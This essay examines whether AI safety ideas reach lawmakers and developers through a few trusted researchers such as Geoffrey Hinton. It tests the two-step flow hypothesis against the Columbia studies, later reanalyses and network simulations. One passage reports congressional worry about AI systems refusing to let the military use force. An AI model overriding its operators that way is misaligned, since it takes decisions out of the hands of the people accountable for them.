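# Do AI safety ideas reach policymakers and developers through a few trusted researchers?

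## What does it mean to say that AI safety ideas spread in two steps?

The two-step flow of communication is a hypothesis that sociologists at Columbia University developed from surveys of Americans in the 1940s and 1950s. It holds that most people take their opinions from acquaintances who follow the news more closely than they do, rather than straight from newspapers and broadcasts. A similar account of AI safety would be that lawmakers, officials and AI companies came to worry about the dangers of artificial intelligence because a few researchers they trusted were worried.

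Remarks by Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, give the two-step account some support. Beyer said he takes seriously the possibility that AI could end humanity because "really thoughtful people, like Dr. Hinton" worry about it. Geoffrey Hinton is a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, the technique behind modern AI. As long as such people were worried, Beyer said, the risk was too serious to ignore, even at odds of one in a thousand. He treated the worry of someone well placed to judge as evidence in itself, and in that remark he did not explain how an AI system would come to kill everyone or why its builders would fail to stop it.

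### The hypothesis and its terms

Elihu Katz, one of the Columbia researchers, reviewed the evidence in *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957). The hypothesis, as he stated it, is that "ideas often flow from radio and print to opinion leaders", who pass them on to "the less active sections of the population".

An opinion leader, in this original sense, is an ordinary person whom acquaintances consult on a subject, such as a neighbour who knows about politics, and not a celebrity or official expert. In *His Master's Voice* (2022), Katz called these people "everyday" opinion leaders and recalled that the researchers suspected them of following political messages in the media more closely than did the people they influenced. Their influence worked through families, friends and other small groups, whose importance for mass communication is a main theme of Katz and Lazarsfeld's *Personal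 Influence* (1955).

A source is the person or group that produced an idea or a piece of evidence. A relay takes an idea from a source and passes it to someone who would not otherwise have encountered it or believed it. For example, a congressman may already know the idea of hostile machines from films but still need someone to persuade him that it is worth considering. In a one-step flow, an idea reaches its audience directly from the source or the media.

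AI safety ideas are arguments and proposals about severe harm from advanced AI and how to prevent it. Many of them concern loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The usual argument begins with superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all fields. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that such a system's goals would match people's, which researchers call the alignment problem. If they didn't match, the system's greater ability would make it very hard to stop. Beyer gave his own version of this argument in an interview for Schar School's *The Future of Fusion Energy and AI with the Hon. Don Beyer* (2026), saying that when humans reached new continents, they killed off the big animals that might compete with them, and that a superintelligence might decide it did not need humans.

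The proposals vary much more than the argument does. In September 2026 ARI (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, joined a coalition that asked Senate leaders for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits of advanced models. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would require the companies building the most powerful systems to disclose risks, submit to independent safety reviews and report dangerous incidents. Other members of Congress wanted a compulsory "kill switch" or a ban on superintelligence. Policymakers can get the argument and the proposal from different sources. For example, Hinton could persuade a senator that loss of control is possible, and the senator could take the text of a bill from a campaign group that Hinton has never met.

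Policymakers here are legislators, their staff, and the officials who write and apply rules. The developers are mainly frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A lawmaker who takes up an idea makes a speech or sponsors a bill, while a company might adopt a frontier safety framework, which is a published policy that ties safeguards to the dangerous capabilities its models reach.

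### Where the model has to stretch

Katz's hypothesis begins with radio and print, which anyone could follow, and opinion leaders differed from other people mostly in paying attention. AI safety ideas took shape largely in technical papers, specialist books and online forums, and attention alone does not help a lawmaker understand much of that material. Beyer, for example, told the Schar School interviewer that he had started an online Stanford course on AI but set it aside after finding that he could not program and had never studied linear algebra. He later enrolled at George Mason University, and in December 2025, aged 75, he was finishing the tenth undergraduate course he needed before starting graduate work in computer science. Few of his colleagues are likely to do the same. By Beyer's count, two of the 535 members of Congress are scientists with doctorates.

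Someone who relays this literature to Congress therefore has more to do than Katz's neighbour, who repeated and interpreted a broadcast that the listener could also have heard. A person relaying an argument about AI has to translate it and vouch for it, because the listener often cannot check the original. This gives that person more power than the 1940s model implies, and makes their mistakes more likely to go unnoticed.

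The contrast was sharper a few years ago. The argument now exists in forms that need no mathematics. In the same interview, Beyer recommended one of them to everybody, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long argued that superintelligence would be fatal.

A second mismatch affects what would count as evidence for the model. The opinion leaders in the original studies were peers of the people they influenced. Hinton is not a senator's peer in that sense, because he does not share the senator's workplace, party or voters. A senator who defers to him is behaving more like a patient with a specialist than like a voter talking politics with a neighbor. If Hinton had persuaded half the Senate, that would show the influence of a prestigious expert, but not that Katz's mechanism works among legislators.

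Legislatures do have opinion leaders of the older kind. David Ramadan, a former state legislator who interviewed Beyer for the Schar School, recalled asking a colleague about agriculture, including the difference between a dairy cow and a meat cow. The colleague could help without being an authority on cattle, because he or she knew more than Ramadan and was someone he could ask.

Beyer plays this part for AI. He described his "small role" on the House's 24-member AI task force as making sure that it did not forget existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival, according to ARLnow's *Bias, deepfakes and “Skynet”-style risks are among Beyer’s AI priorities*. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he and Trahan led a bipartisan group of ten members in pressing House leaders to act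 on AI. Lawmakers also discuss AI with each other without such a leader. According to Rep. Min's office's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), members of a congressional subcommittee held a roundtable in April 2026 where each voiced worries about the technology, from chatbots handling sensitive government data to AI systems refusing to let the military use lethal force.

So Beyer takes part in both steps. He cites Hinton as a reason for his own concern, and he presses that concern on colleagues who may never have listened to Hinton. The two relationships probably serve different purposes. An eminent scientist can make an outlandish claim respectable, while a fellow member can judge what it would mean for a bill or a committee, and whether it is politically safe to mention. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, tried to combine the two by inviting colleagues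 to hear from experts. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, reported that Sanders had arranged a closed, bipartisan session for 16 September with Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra.

### Four conditions

The claim that AI safety ideas spread through a few trusted researchers is really several claims, and any of them could be false while the others are true. It requires:

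- Mediation: the recipient got the idea from someone who had got it elsewhere.
- Concentration: a few people account for most of the passing on.
- Trust: the recipient's acceptance depended on who was speaking.
- Separation: the relay is not the source.

Beyer's remark about Hinton is weak evidence of mediation. People often cite an authority for a belief they reached in some other way, and politicians have particular reason to, since a Nobel laureate is easier to defend in public than a popular book. To establish mediation, we would need to know what Beyer thought before and after he encountered Hinton's views. He seems to have been gathering opinions from several sources. In an interview, FedScoop's *Leading AI-focused congressman on legislative prospects for the tech*, he said he did not know how real the existential risks were and was trying to learn as much as he could. He added that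 he did not want to be "calmed down by people who don't take the risk seriously", which suggests that he was already choosing whom to listen to.

By May 2026 Beyer was in direct touch with Hinton. In Practical AI's podcast interview *U.S. Congressman Beyer on AI challenges facing America and the World* (2026), he mentioned a conversation with Hinton the week before. He reported one idea from it, that a society made rich by AI might begin by giving everyone free health care. Later in the interview he talked about extinction, without crediting Hinton, and said that virtually all his friends and constituents were concerned about it. If that is right, some of the pressure on him was coming from his constituents.

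Testing whether AI safety ideas pass through only a few people requires counting who briefed whom, and no single case can settle it. Hinton's name certainly recurs. At a 2026 event hosted by Sanders, the Chinese scholars Xue Lan and Zeng Yi were asked whether "Nobel Prize winner Dr Geoffrey Hinton" exaggerates in putting the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%, according to a transcript published by the newsletter Pekingnology. But counting such mentions mostly measures fame. If a hundred advisers each quoted Hinton to a different lawmaker, his name would appear in every conversation even though many different people had passed the ideas on.

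The remark is better evidence of trust, because Beyer gives the quality of the people as his reason. But nobody can test whether he would have dismissed the same argument from a stranger. The message can also change how much a listener trusts the messenger. In September 2026 a senior House Democrat, speaking anonymously in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026), said that people who bring "extreme predictions" about AI usually damage their own credibility. A trusted person who passed on the idea to a listener like that might lose the listener's trust.

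Much of a relay's usefulness comes from being separate from the source. When a relay has examined someone else's argument and chosen to pass it on, the recipient gets a second opinion rather than only the author's word. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, seems to have recognized this. His institute is among the oldest sources of the loss-of-control argument, yet in a written statement to senators he quoted an outsider, Hinton, who had observed that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones.

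Hinton is hard to classify. He is a relay for the case about losing control of AI, because others worked out most of it before he took it up. But he is a source on how neural networks learn and how capable they might become, because there he speaks from his own research. The same person can therefore meet the separation condition for one claim in a briefing but not for another.

### Other routes

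If AI safety ideas don't spread through intermediaries, they most likely reach people directly. Beyer's reading of Yudkowsky and Soares is one example, and the alarm in Congress in September 2026 is a larger one. As Solender reported, Jacob Coxon, who had quit Anthropic after four months as a researcher there, wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Within days, dozens of members of Congress had called for action. Coxon's post was public, so members could read it without an adviser's help. Although he was not a Nobel laureate, trust may still have mattered, since he had worked at the company he was describing and had given up his equity to speak. A one-step flow can depend on the speaker's credibility as much as a two-step flow does, but only a two-step flow has an intermediary between the source and the recipient.

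Ideas may also spread in more than two steps. In testimony to a House committee, Beall (2025) told members that Nobel laureates "speak in unison of existential risk" from superintelligence. The members were at least two steps away from the laureates' reasoning, and further from the writers some of those laureates had drawn on. A staff member who summarises the hearing for an absent congresswoman adds another step. Katz's hypothesis offers little help with such chains, where it is hard to tell which person did the persuading, or whether the person the last recipient trusted had ever examined the argument.

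The remaining alternative is that people who already hold the idea take jobs at the institution, so nobody has to persuade it. This is a serious possibility, particularly for developers. When Coxon published his warning, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who both still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed with it. A company that hires enough people with such views will tend to produce safety policies, and an outside observer could easily mistake this for the result of persuasion. One way to tell the difference is to compare when executives and engineers became convinced with when they joined. If they changed their minds after joining, somebody or something reached them there, but if they arrived convinced, they had been persuaded earlier, perhaps by a book they read as students.

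## What did the original two-step studies find?

Sociologists at Columbia spent more than a decade trying to establish who had changed whose mind. In three main studies, they found good evidence that people discuss their choices with acquaintances and turn to some more than others. They found much weaker evidence that the acquaintances people turned to most were passing on ideas from the media.

### Voters in Erie County

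Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet wanted to see how voters made up their minds during the 1940 presidential election. A single poll questions each voter only once, so they used a panel, a group of people interviewed repeatedly. *Erie County Study, 1940* (Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet, 2006), the record that accompanies the archived data, describes four groups of about 600 people each, drawn from a stratified random sample of one Ohio county. Interviewers went back to one group every month from May to November and to each of the other three only once. The extra groups let the team check whether repeated interviews changed people's answers.

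The team published the results in 1944 as *The People's Choice*. They had asked people whether they had recently tried to convince anyone of their political ideas, and whether anyone had recently asked their advice on a political question. They classified those who said yes as opinion leaders. Nobody checked the answers, so a voter who talked about politics but influenced no one could be counted. Beyer's description of his own part on the House AI task force is also self-reported.

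The hypothesis came from two results. Voters who decided late or changed their minds often said other people had influenced them, which the researchers had not expected. Opinion leaders, who were found at every social level, followed the campaign in newspapers and on the radio more closely than other voters did. If voters took in more from people than from the media, the leaders were perhaps passing the media's ideas on to them.

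The book gives this idea little space. Todd Gitlin, a sociologist and severe critic of the Columbia school, observed in *Media Sociology* (1978) that it appears only as an afterthought at the end. Katz, a member of the school, agreed on this point, calling it a "brilliant afterthought" in his 1987 lecture *Communications Research Since Lazarsfeld*.

The two-step flow was an afterthought, so the team had not collected the data to test it. A random sample of a county consists mostly of strangers, and although the interviewers knew which respondents gave political advice, they had not recorded whom any of them talked to. The results fit the two-step flow, but they fit equally well a county where keen voters read the papers and argue with each other while uninterested voters talk politics with nobody. Katz made this objection himself in his 1957 review, *The Two-Step Flow of Communication*.

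### Women in Decatur

Lazarsfeld's next attempt had a commercial sponsor, the publisher McFadden. As Kollár (2015) tells the story in *Decatur*, McFadden owned *True Story*, a magazine that sold mainly to low-income working-class women, whom advertisers did not much want to reach. Lazarsfeld had found that every social class had opinion leaders and that they read a lot of magazines. If this was right, women who saw an advertisement in *True Story* might recommend the product to their friends. McFadden paid $20,000 for a study, on the one condition that it deal only with women.

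To choose the town, the researchers listed the 28 cities in seven Midwestern states with between 50,000 and 80,000 people, removed the suburban ones, and compared the remaining 18 on 36 measures such as income, schooling and magazine reading. Decatur, Illinois, was the most typical. The sociologist C. Wright Mills ran the fieldwork there in June, August and December 1945, with a sample of 718 women over 16.

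This time a woman counted as an opinion leader if she said in two separate interviews that someone had recently asked her advice, or if she said so only once but thought other women consulted her more than most. The interviewers asked about four subjects: household shopping, fashion, public affairs and films.

The more important improvement was that when a woman said she had influenced someone, or that someone had influenced her, interviewers tried to find the other person and ask. Most of the people they reached confirmed that the conversation had taken place. This is much better than taking one person's word for it, but the interviewers could not reach everyone, and two people can agree that they talked about coffee without knowing whether the talk made any difference. To show a two-step flow, the researchers also had to establish where the adviser got the idea.

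Katz and Lazarsfeld published the study in 1955 as *Personal Influence*. Its most durable finding is that different people lead opinion on different subjects. By Kollár's account, 38% of married women under 45 with two or more children were leaders on shopping, compared with 23% of those with smaller families, 20% of young single women and 16% of older wives. Women who ran large households had experience that others wanted to learn from. On fashion and films, women more often turned to the young and unmarried, and on public affairs to women of higher social standing. Few women led on several subjects at once. On this evidence, the colleague whom David Ramadan consulted about cattle would not have had any special influence over his views on AI.

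Social class made little difference to shopping advice. Among high-status women, 27% were leaders, compared with 21% of low-status women, and about two-thirds of the shopping leaders had the same status as the women they advised. Advice that crossed class lines went up as often as down. Sociability mattered far more. Women with many friends and club memberships were about two and a half times as likely to be leaders as those with few.

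About half the women had recently switched to a new product or brand, and personal influence played a part in up to a third of those switches. That is a large share for casual talk among neighbours, but most switches involved no personal influence.

Mills and Lazarsfeld fell out partly over what the study meant. Lazarsfeld thought opinions spread among equals, while Mills thought influence ran downward from people with power. The shopping results favour Lazarsfeld, but the results on public affairs, the subject closest to AI legislation, give Mills more support.

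### Doctors and a new antibiotic

A third study relied less on memory. James Coleman, Katz and Herbert Menzel followed doctors in four small Illinois cities as they began prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic that the drug company Lederle launched in November 1953. The team searched prescription records to find out when each of 125 general practitioners first used it. Interviewers also asked 228 doctors, including specialists, to name up to three colleagues they discussed their practice with and up to three whose advice they sought.

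The researchers could therefore map who consulted whom and mark when each general practitioner adopted the drug. They found that doctors whom many colleagues named tended to adopt it early, and that in the first months doctors with ties to each other often started at about the same time. They concluded that the drug had spread partly by social contagion, in which one person's adoption makes the people around them more likely to adopt too. Their book, *Medical Innovation* (1966), became a standard demonstration of this process, and other researchers used its data for decades to test new theories of contagion.

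The design was an advance on Decatur, where the evidence for influence was what people remembered. But the team inferred persuasion from timing, which can be misleading, and had not observed any doctor persuading another.

### How a common cause can look like influence

*Medical Innovation Revisited* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 2001) quotes an example from the sociologist Max Weber. When a shower begins, people in the street put up their umbrellas at about the same time. They are all reacting to the rain, but someone who recorded only the umbrellas might conclude that they were copying each other.

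With a drug the error is harder to spot, because the common cause builds up over months. Suppose doctors ignore each other completely, and a company sends all of them more and more advertising. Among doctors who have not yet tried the drug, the chance of starting rises steadily from 5% in the second month to 15% in the seventh. Almost none of a typical doctor's friends have adopted it in the second month, but more than a third have by the seventh. A researcher who pools all the months will find that doctors with many friends who have adopted the drug are much more likely to adopt it than doctors with few. This looks like influence even though the friends had no effect, because the advertising raised both the share of friends who had adopted the drug and the chance that a doctor would start using it.

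Van den Bulte and Lilien thought something like this had happened in Illinois. Lederle budgeted for 105 mailings to every doctor in the United States in tetracycline's first year, on top of journal advertisements and visits from sales representatives. "We swamped them", one representative recalled. The doctors also had little reason to seek a colleague's opinion, because tetracycline closely resembled drugs they already prescribed, it had fewer side effects, and they could see within days whether it was working.

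To test the idea, they estimated each doctor's chance of adopting in a given month, provided that the doctor had not already done so:

chance of adopting = F(a × characteristics + b × exposure)

F is a function that turns any score into a probability between 0 and 1. The characteristics include the doctor's age, how many journals the doctor received, and whether it was summer, when infections are rarer. Exposure is roughly the share of the doctor's contacts who had adopted by the month before. If b is clearly above zero, doctors with more contacts who have adopted adopt sooner themselves, as contagion predicts.

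They tried four measures of exposure. Two counted the colleagues whom a doctor talked to or consulted. The other two counted colleagues who held a similar position in the network, whom a doctor might copy for fear of falling behind. With advertising left out, the effect of exposure, b, was statistically significant for all four measures, and the odds of adopting were two to three times as high for a doctor with maximum exposure as for one with none.

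Van den Bulte and Lilien then added advertising to the model, which they measured by counting pages of tetracycline advertisements in three magazines that doctors widely read. Since doctors remember old advertisements for a while, each month's total was that month's pages plus three-quarters of the previous month's total. With advertising included, none of the four contagion effects was significant, and two turned negative. A version without contagion fitted the records about as well.

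Once the model controlled for how many journals a doctor received, the number of colleagues who named that doctor as an adviser no longer helped predict early adoption. The opinion leaders seem to have adopted early because they read more. This supports the first step of the two-step flow, from the media to the leaders, but not the second.

The reanalysis does not prove that advertising sold the drug. The advertising measure was the same for every doctor in a given month, so it would also pick up anything else that grew over the same period, such as favourable journal articles. It was also closely correlated with exposure, at about 0.7 to 0.8, which would make their effects hard to separate statistically. Van den Bulte and Lilien acknowledged that their model treats hearing about a drug and judging it as one event, so strong advertising at the first stage could hide a weaker influence from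 colleagues at the second.

Comparing doctors within each month avoids some of this difficulty, because they all faced the same national campaign. If colleagues mattered, doctors whose contacts had already adopted the drug should have been more likely to start that month than doctors whose contacts had not. Van den Bulte and Lilien point out that two earlier reanalyses, by Marsden and Podolny (1990) and Strang and Tuma (1993), had in effect made this comparison and found no significant difference. Burt (1987), in *Social Contagion and Innovation*, had also concluded that contagion was not the main force behind the drug's spread, although he was trying to find out which kind of contagion was at work.

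A later reanalysis, which let the underlying rate of adoption vary by city and month, again found that a doctor's network mattered. Contagion does seem to occur with other products. *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion* (Iyengar, Van den Bulte and Valente, 2011) found contagion among doctors prescribing a newer drug, even after allowing for marketing. Its strength depended on whether doctors saw themselves as opinion leaders and on how heavily their contacts used the drug. Doctors probably do influence each other's prescribing in some cases, but the most famous study of this influence is poor evidence for it.

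Anyone who studies Congress could make the same mistake. Dozens of members called for action on AI within days of Jacob Coxon's post in September 2026. A researcher who had mapped their friendships would probably have found that members who spoke out tended to have friends who had also spoken out. But Coxon's post could have produced that pattern even if no members had talked to each other.

The doctors, though, had little need of each other's advice, because everything they read favored using the drug. Lawmakers read conflicting claims about the dangers of AI, and they can't find out within days whether a policy works by trying it. If Van den Bulte and Lilien are right about why contagion was weak in Illinois, we should expect it to be stronger in Congress.

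### What Katz concluded in 1957

Katz reviewed the hypothesis in 1957, before these criticisms appeared. He looked at the Erie County and Decatur studies, the first results from the study of doctors, and two other studies by the Columbia group, and judged the hypothesis "largely corroborated and considerably refined". He had worked on two of the studies himself, so his review was not independent.

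Opinion leaders and their followers usually belonged to the same families, friendships and workplaces, and someone who led on one subject could follow on another. A person's influence depended on who they were, what they knew and whom they knew. For example, a fashion leader might embody the taste her friends admired, while a doctor might be influential because he attended meetings in other cities and brought back news.

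Katz also found that opinion leaders followed the media more than other people did, but that most of them were "primarily affected not by the communication media but by still other people" (quoted in Van den Ban's 1964 paper, *A Revision of the Two-step Flow of Communications Hypothesis*). If so, the two-step hypothesis left out some steps, and an idea might pass through many people after appearing in a newspaper. The studies could not show how many, because none of them followed an idea from its source to the last person who adopted it. Later researchers studied these longer chains using simulations and social media data.

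The finding also weakens the case for focusing on the last person to pass an idea on. Suppose a senator credits a colleague, who credits an aide, who credits a friend at a think tank. A survey of the senator would record the colleague as the opinion leader, even though the friend may have done the most to decide which argument was worth passing on.

### Hearing about something and deciding about it

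Other researchers soon objected that most people don't need an opinion leader to tell them the news. In 1960 Paul Deutschmann and Wayne Danielson reported on how Americans had learned of several major events, including President Eisenhower's stroke in 1957. Most had heard first from the media, and the two researchers advised caution in applying the two-step flow to how information first spreads. Van den Ban describes a similar result from Deutschmann and Frank Pinner, who asked about two events in an American election campaign. More than 80% of the people who knew about the events had first learned of them from the media.

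Very dramatic news can be an exception. According to research that Van den Ban summarises, more than half the population first heard from another person that President Kennedy had been shot. Those people usually then turned to radio, television or newspapers to confirm the news and find out more. This order is close to the reverse of the two-step flow.

One reply is that the hypothesis was mainly about how people make up their minds, not how they first hear the news. A voter may learn from the radio that Willkie has made a speech and still ask a brother-in-law what to make of it. Van den Ban tested this distinction on all the farmers in three Dutch communities, about a hundred in each. He asked them which source usually mattered most when they first learned of a new farming method, and which mattered most when they decided whether to use it. Coleman, Katz and Menzel had asked the Illinois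 doctors a similar question, and 87 of them recalled the sources they had come across before adopting tetracycline.

| Source | When first hearing of it | When deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch farmers: mass media | 75% | 4% |
| Dutch farmers: other farmers | 11% | 51% |
| Dutch farmers: agricultural adviser | 3% | 20% |
| Illinois doctors: sales representatives | 52% | 5% |
| Illinois doctors: direct mail | 22% | 14% |
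| Illinois doctors: journal articles | 6% | 21% |
| Illinois doctors: drug company periodicals | 3% | 21% |
| Illinois doctors: colleagues | 10% | 28% |

The farmers' answers do not fit easily with the idea of two separate groups, one that follows the media and another that listens to the first. Three-quarters of the farmers named the media as their main source for first hearing of new methods, and three-quarters named personal contacts as their main source when deciding, so at least half must have relied on the media first and on people later. Only 33 of the 303 farmers said they usually heard first from another farmer. These 33 had very little influence over others, as the original hypothesis would predict, but they were too few to support a general theory.

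Among the doctors the shift towards people is much weaker. Colleagues became more important as the decision approached, but so did journals and the drug companies' periodicals, and some form of print was still the last source for more than half the doctors. Sales representatives, who were also personal contacts, mattered mostly at the beginning. The idea that the media inform and people persuade is therefore too simple. The doctors seem to have moved from sources that were trying to sell them something towards sources they trusted more, although the drug companies' periodicals do not fit that explanation.

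Both sets of figures depend on people's memories of what influenced them, and Van den Ban asked about new methods in general rather than a particular one. People may also underrate the media, because a conversation with a neighbour is easier to remember than the tenth article on a subject. Deutschmann and Pinner found some support for this, in that many people whose only influence was the media still shifted their voting intentions to some extent.

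Van den Ban's study of farmers also bears on a dispute over whether people take advice from equals or from people of higher standing. The farmers chose friends of roughly their own standing, but when he asked them to name good farmers, they named men with far more influence. In the two communities with modern farms, they named farmers at least four points above themselves on a ten-point scale of influence three to four times as often as chance would predict. The people whose advice they sought fell in between. He suggested that people will cross a social barrier for information they badly need, such as a method that could change their income, and pick up the rest in casual talk with people like themselves.

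If he was right, a congressman who thinks AI could end humanity has a strong reason to seek out the most expert person he can find, while a colleague with only a passing interest is more likely to pick up a view in casual conversation.

Anyone tracing an idea about AI can learn more by asking a policymaker both "Where did you first hear that AI might escape human control?" and "Who convinced you that it was worth writing a bill about?" The first answer will usually be a newspaper, a film or a post online, while the second may be a person. An investigator who asked only the first question could therefore find a one-step flow in an office where the second question might have shown a two-step flow.

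### Did the studies hide the power of the media?

Gitlin saw a more basic problem in the studies' design, which he said made it very likely from the start that people would conclude the media were weak. The Columbia researchers looked for changes in individual opinions over a few weeks or months, because a survey can measure those, and found few that they could trace to the media. In Gitlin's view, the main power of broadcasting was to settle which political questions seemed normal and legitimate, and which movements seemed respectable. This power works over years, often by keeping opinion where it is, so a survey designed to measure change will record it as no effect.

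He also objected to comparing a broadcaster's influence with a neighbour's as if they were amounts of the same thing. Suppose the newspapers present an election as a contest over taxes, and a neighbour then persuades a voter that Willkie has the better tax policy. The voter will credit the neighbour. The newspapers may have had more to do with the result, because they made taxes the issue, but no interview question would reveal that.

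Katz and Lazarsfeld had anticipated part of this criticism. As Gitlin acknowledged, they warned in the footnotes of *Personal Influence* that they were studying only short campaigns, and that the media might prove much more powerful over longer periods. He complained that other scholars repeated the theory without the warnings. He added that most later attempts to replicate the two-step flow had contradicted or heavily qualified it, and that the Decatur results themselves failed in important ways to support it.

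In his 1987 lecture, Katz conceded some of the argument. He said Gitlin's strong point was that if the media mostly preserve the status quo, then reinforcing existing opinions, which researchers had treated as a disappointing result, might be the powerful effect they were looking for. But he denied that the Columbia group had ever equated studying the media with studying short campaigns. In 1948 Lazarsfeld had set out sixteen kinds of media research, including research on how a single novel, *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, affected relations between North and South before the Civil War.

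Katz also defended the idea of the opinion leader. He thought Gitlin treated leaders as mere channels for the media, and argued that they choose what to pass on and interpret it for others. He believed the original findings about campaigns had held up, because decades of further research had failed to show that campaigns change large numbers of minds. He thought Gitlin's alternative would be hard to test, because someone would have to show that society would have changed faster without the media.

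Gitlin was right that a lack of short-run change does not show that the media are weak, and Katz was right that the larger claim is very hard to test. Their disagreement matters for AI because most lawmakers had absorbed stories about dangerous machines long before any researcher briefed them. Films and news coverage may have made the briefings easier to believe or to dismiss. A study that began with the first briefing and counted changes of mind would attribute the outcome entirely to the researchers, whether the briefings succeeded or failed.

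## Do a few influential people carry ideas in large networks?

The Columbia studies showed that some people advise their acquaintances more than others do. Many later writers assumed that these people determine which ideas spread through a whole society. Everett Rogers, who wrote a standard textbook on the spread of innovations, thought that adoption of an innovation takes off once opinion leaders adopt it and tell others about it. But an opinion leader who persuades four friends changes only four minds unless those friends go on to persuade other people.

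Watts and Dodds (2007), in *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation*, used computer simulations to find out when a few influential people drive the spread of ideas through a large network. They pointed out that the S-shaped adoption curve, which Rogers had credited to opinion leaders, also appears in models where everyone is identical. A slow start followed by rapid adoption is therefore not evidence that opinion leaders spread the idea.

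### The threshold model

Each person in the model either has or has not adopted an idea. Everyone has a threshold, which is the share of their contacts who must adopt before they will:

person i adopts if bᵢ ≥ φᵢ

Here bᵢ is the share of person i's contacts who have adopted and φᵢ is that person's threshold. The simulation begins when one person adopts for reasons outside the model. Some of that person's contacts may then reach their thresholds and adopt, which may lead some of their own contacts to adopt, and so on. Watts and Dodds call the whole sequence of adoptions a cascade.

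A network of six people is small enough to work through by hand. Ben, Cal, Dee, Eve and Flo sit in a circle, and each knows the two people next to them. Ann knows all five, so she has five contacts and everyone else has three.

Suppose everyone's threshold is one-third. If Ann adopts first, the other five all follow at once, because she is one of each person's three contacts. If Cal adopts first, Ben and Dee follow. Ann then joins because three of her five contacts have adopted, and so do Eve and Flo, who each now have one adopter among their three contacts. Everyone adopts in both cases, but it happens faster when Ann goes first.

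If everyone's threshold is one-half, neither of them spreads the idea. Ann can speak to the whole group, but she is only one of each person's three contacts.

Now suppose Ben's threshold returns to one-third while the others stay at one-half. If Ann adopts first, Ben follows. Cal and Flo then each have two adopters among their three contacts, so they adopt, and then Dee and Eve do too. If Cal adopts first, Ben follows, but nobody else does, because Ann has only two adopters among her five contacts and the others have at most one among their three.

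| Thresholds | Adopters if Ann starts | Adopters if Cal starts |
|---|---|---|
| One-third for everyone | 6 | 6 |
| One-half for everyone | 1 | 1 |
| One-third for Ben, one-half for the rest | 6 | 2 |

Ann's extra contacts affect the outcome only in the last case, when a cascade is barely possible, and even there she needs Ben.

### What happened with 10,000 people

Watts and Dodds ran the same process on random networks of 10,000 people, generating a new network each time. They defined influential people as the 10% who influenced the most others, and compared cascades that began with these people to cascades that began with average people.

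The number of contacts people had affected how far an idea spread much more than who adopted it first. If people adopt an idea once at least 18% of their contacts have, someone with five contacts needs only one of them to adopt it (20%), but someone with six needs two, because one is only 17%. In a sparse network, most people are easy to influence but there is soon no one left to reach, while in a dense one an idea could reach everyone but hardly anyone will adopt it after a single contact does. Large cascades happened only at densities in between, where almost anyone could start one.

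Influential people started larger cascades than average people, but usually not by much. When the average person influenced three others, an influential person influenced about six but started cascades that were barely bigger. Influential people's advantage was greater than their number of contacts would suggest only in a narrow range of network densities, close to the density at which large cascades became impossible.

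Under most conditions that Watts and Dodds tried, large cascades depended mainly on a critical mass of easily influenced people. These people adopted an idea once one of their contacts had, and they were connected to enough others like themselves to carry it across the network. Watts and Dodds did not conclude that influential people don't exist or never matter.

They compared a large cascade to a forest fire, whose size nobody would attribute to an exceptional spark. After an idea has spread, one can always find the people who took it up first and describe what was special about them. But in the simulations, their identities were often "accidents of timing and location".

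### Objections to the assumptions

The basic model could understate the effect of influential people, because its most influential person reaches only about four times as many people as the average person. Watts and Dodds therefore tried networks with much larger differences, in which the average person still influenced three others but one person influenced 119. Influential people mattered more in these networks. At the lowest density that allowed large cascades, the cascades they started were more than ten times the average size. But cascades were generally smaller than in the basic model, because the easily influenced people who had to pass the idea on had fewer contacts.

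Real acquaintances also form groups, which random networks lack. Adding groups made influential people less important. In some tightly grouped networks, they started smaller cascades than average people did, because they were connected mostly to other well-connected people, who were hard to influence.

The threshold rule may misrepresent popular people. It makes them hard to persuade, since one adopter is a small part of a large circle, but they may hear about things early and adopt them readily. Watts and Dodds therefore also tried a model from epidemiology in which each contact with an adopter carries the same chance of infection. Well-connected people adopted sooner in this model, and in sparse networks the most connected were among the very first to adopt. But well-connected people had even less of an advantage in starting large cascades than under the threshold rule, because average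 people started them too.

These variations answer some of the criticism, but they are all simulations. Watts and Dodds had to invent their networks because it is hard to find out who influences whom in the real world, as Science News' *The Power of Being Influenced* explained. Every version also assumes that adopters make other people more likely to adopt, never less. This assumption poorly describes a legislature, where a proposal can lose votes in one party because the other party supports it.

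Watts and Dodds also left out broadcasters, columnists and popular bloggers because they were studying influence between acquaintances. We can't use their results to dismiss the influence of someone like Geoffrey Hinton, who reaches most of his audience through interviews and speeches. The results are relevant, though, to members of Congress who hear Hinton and then try to persuade their colleagues.

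### Who passed things on, on Twitter

Social media gave researchers a record of who passed what to whom, which the Columbia group never had. In *Everyone's an Influencer* (2011), Bakshy, Hofman and colleagues tracked 74 million postings of web links by 1.6 million Twitter users over two months in 2009. They counted it as influence when a user posted a link that an account they followed had already posted. Watts was on the team, so the study is not a fully independent check on his simulations.

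Most links were never reposted. The average cascade contained 1.14 people, including the person who started it. The team then tried to predict how widely each person's links would spread in the second month from that person's record in the first. The only useful predictors were the person's number of followers and how often those followers had reposted the person's links before.

When the team sorted users into groups by these two measures, the predictions explained 98% of the variation in the groups' averages, but only 34% of the variation among individual users. Large cascades tended to start with people who had many followers and a record of success, but most people with those advantages did not start any. Paid raters also judged the content of about 800 of the links. The more interesting links spread further on average, but adding the ratings did not improve the predictions.

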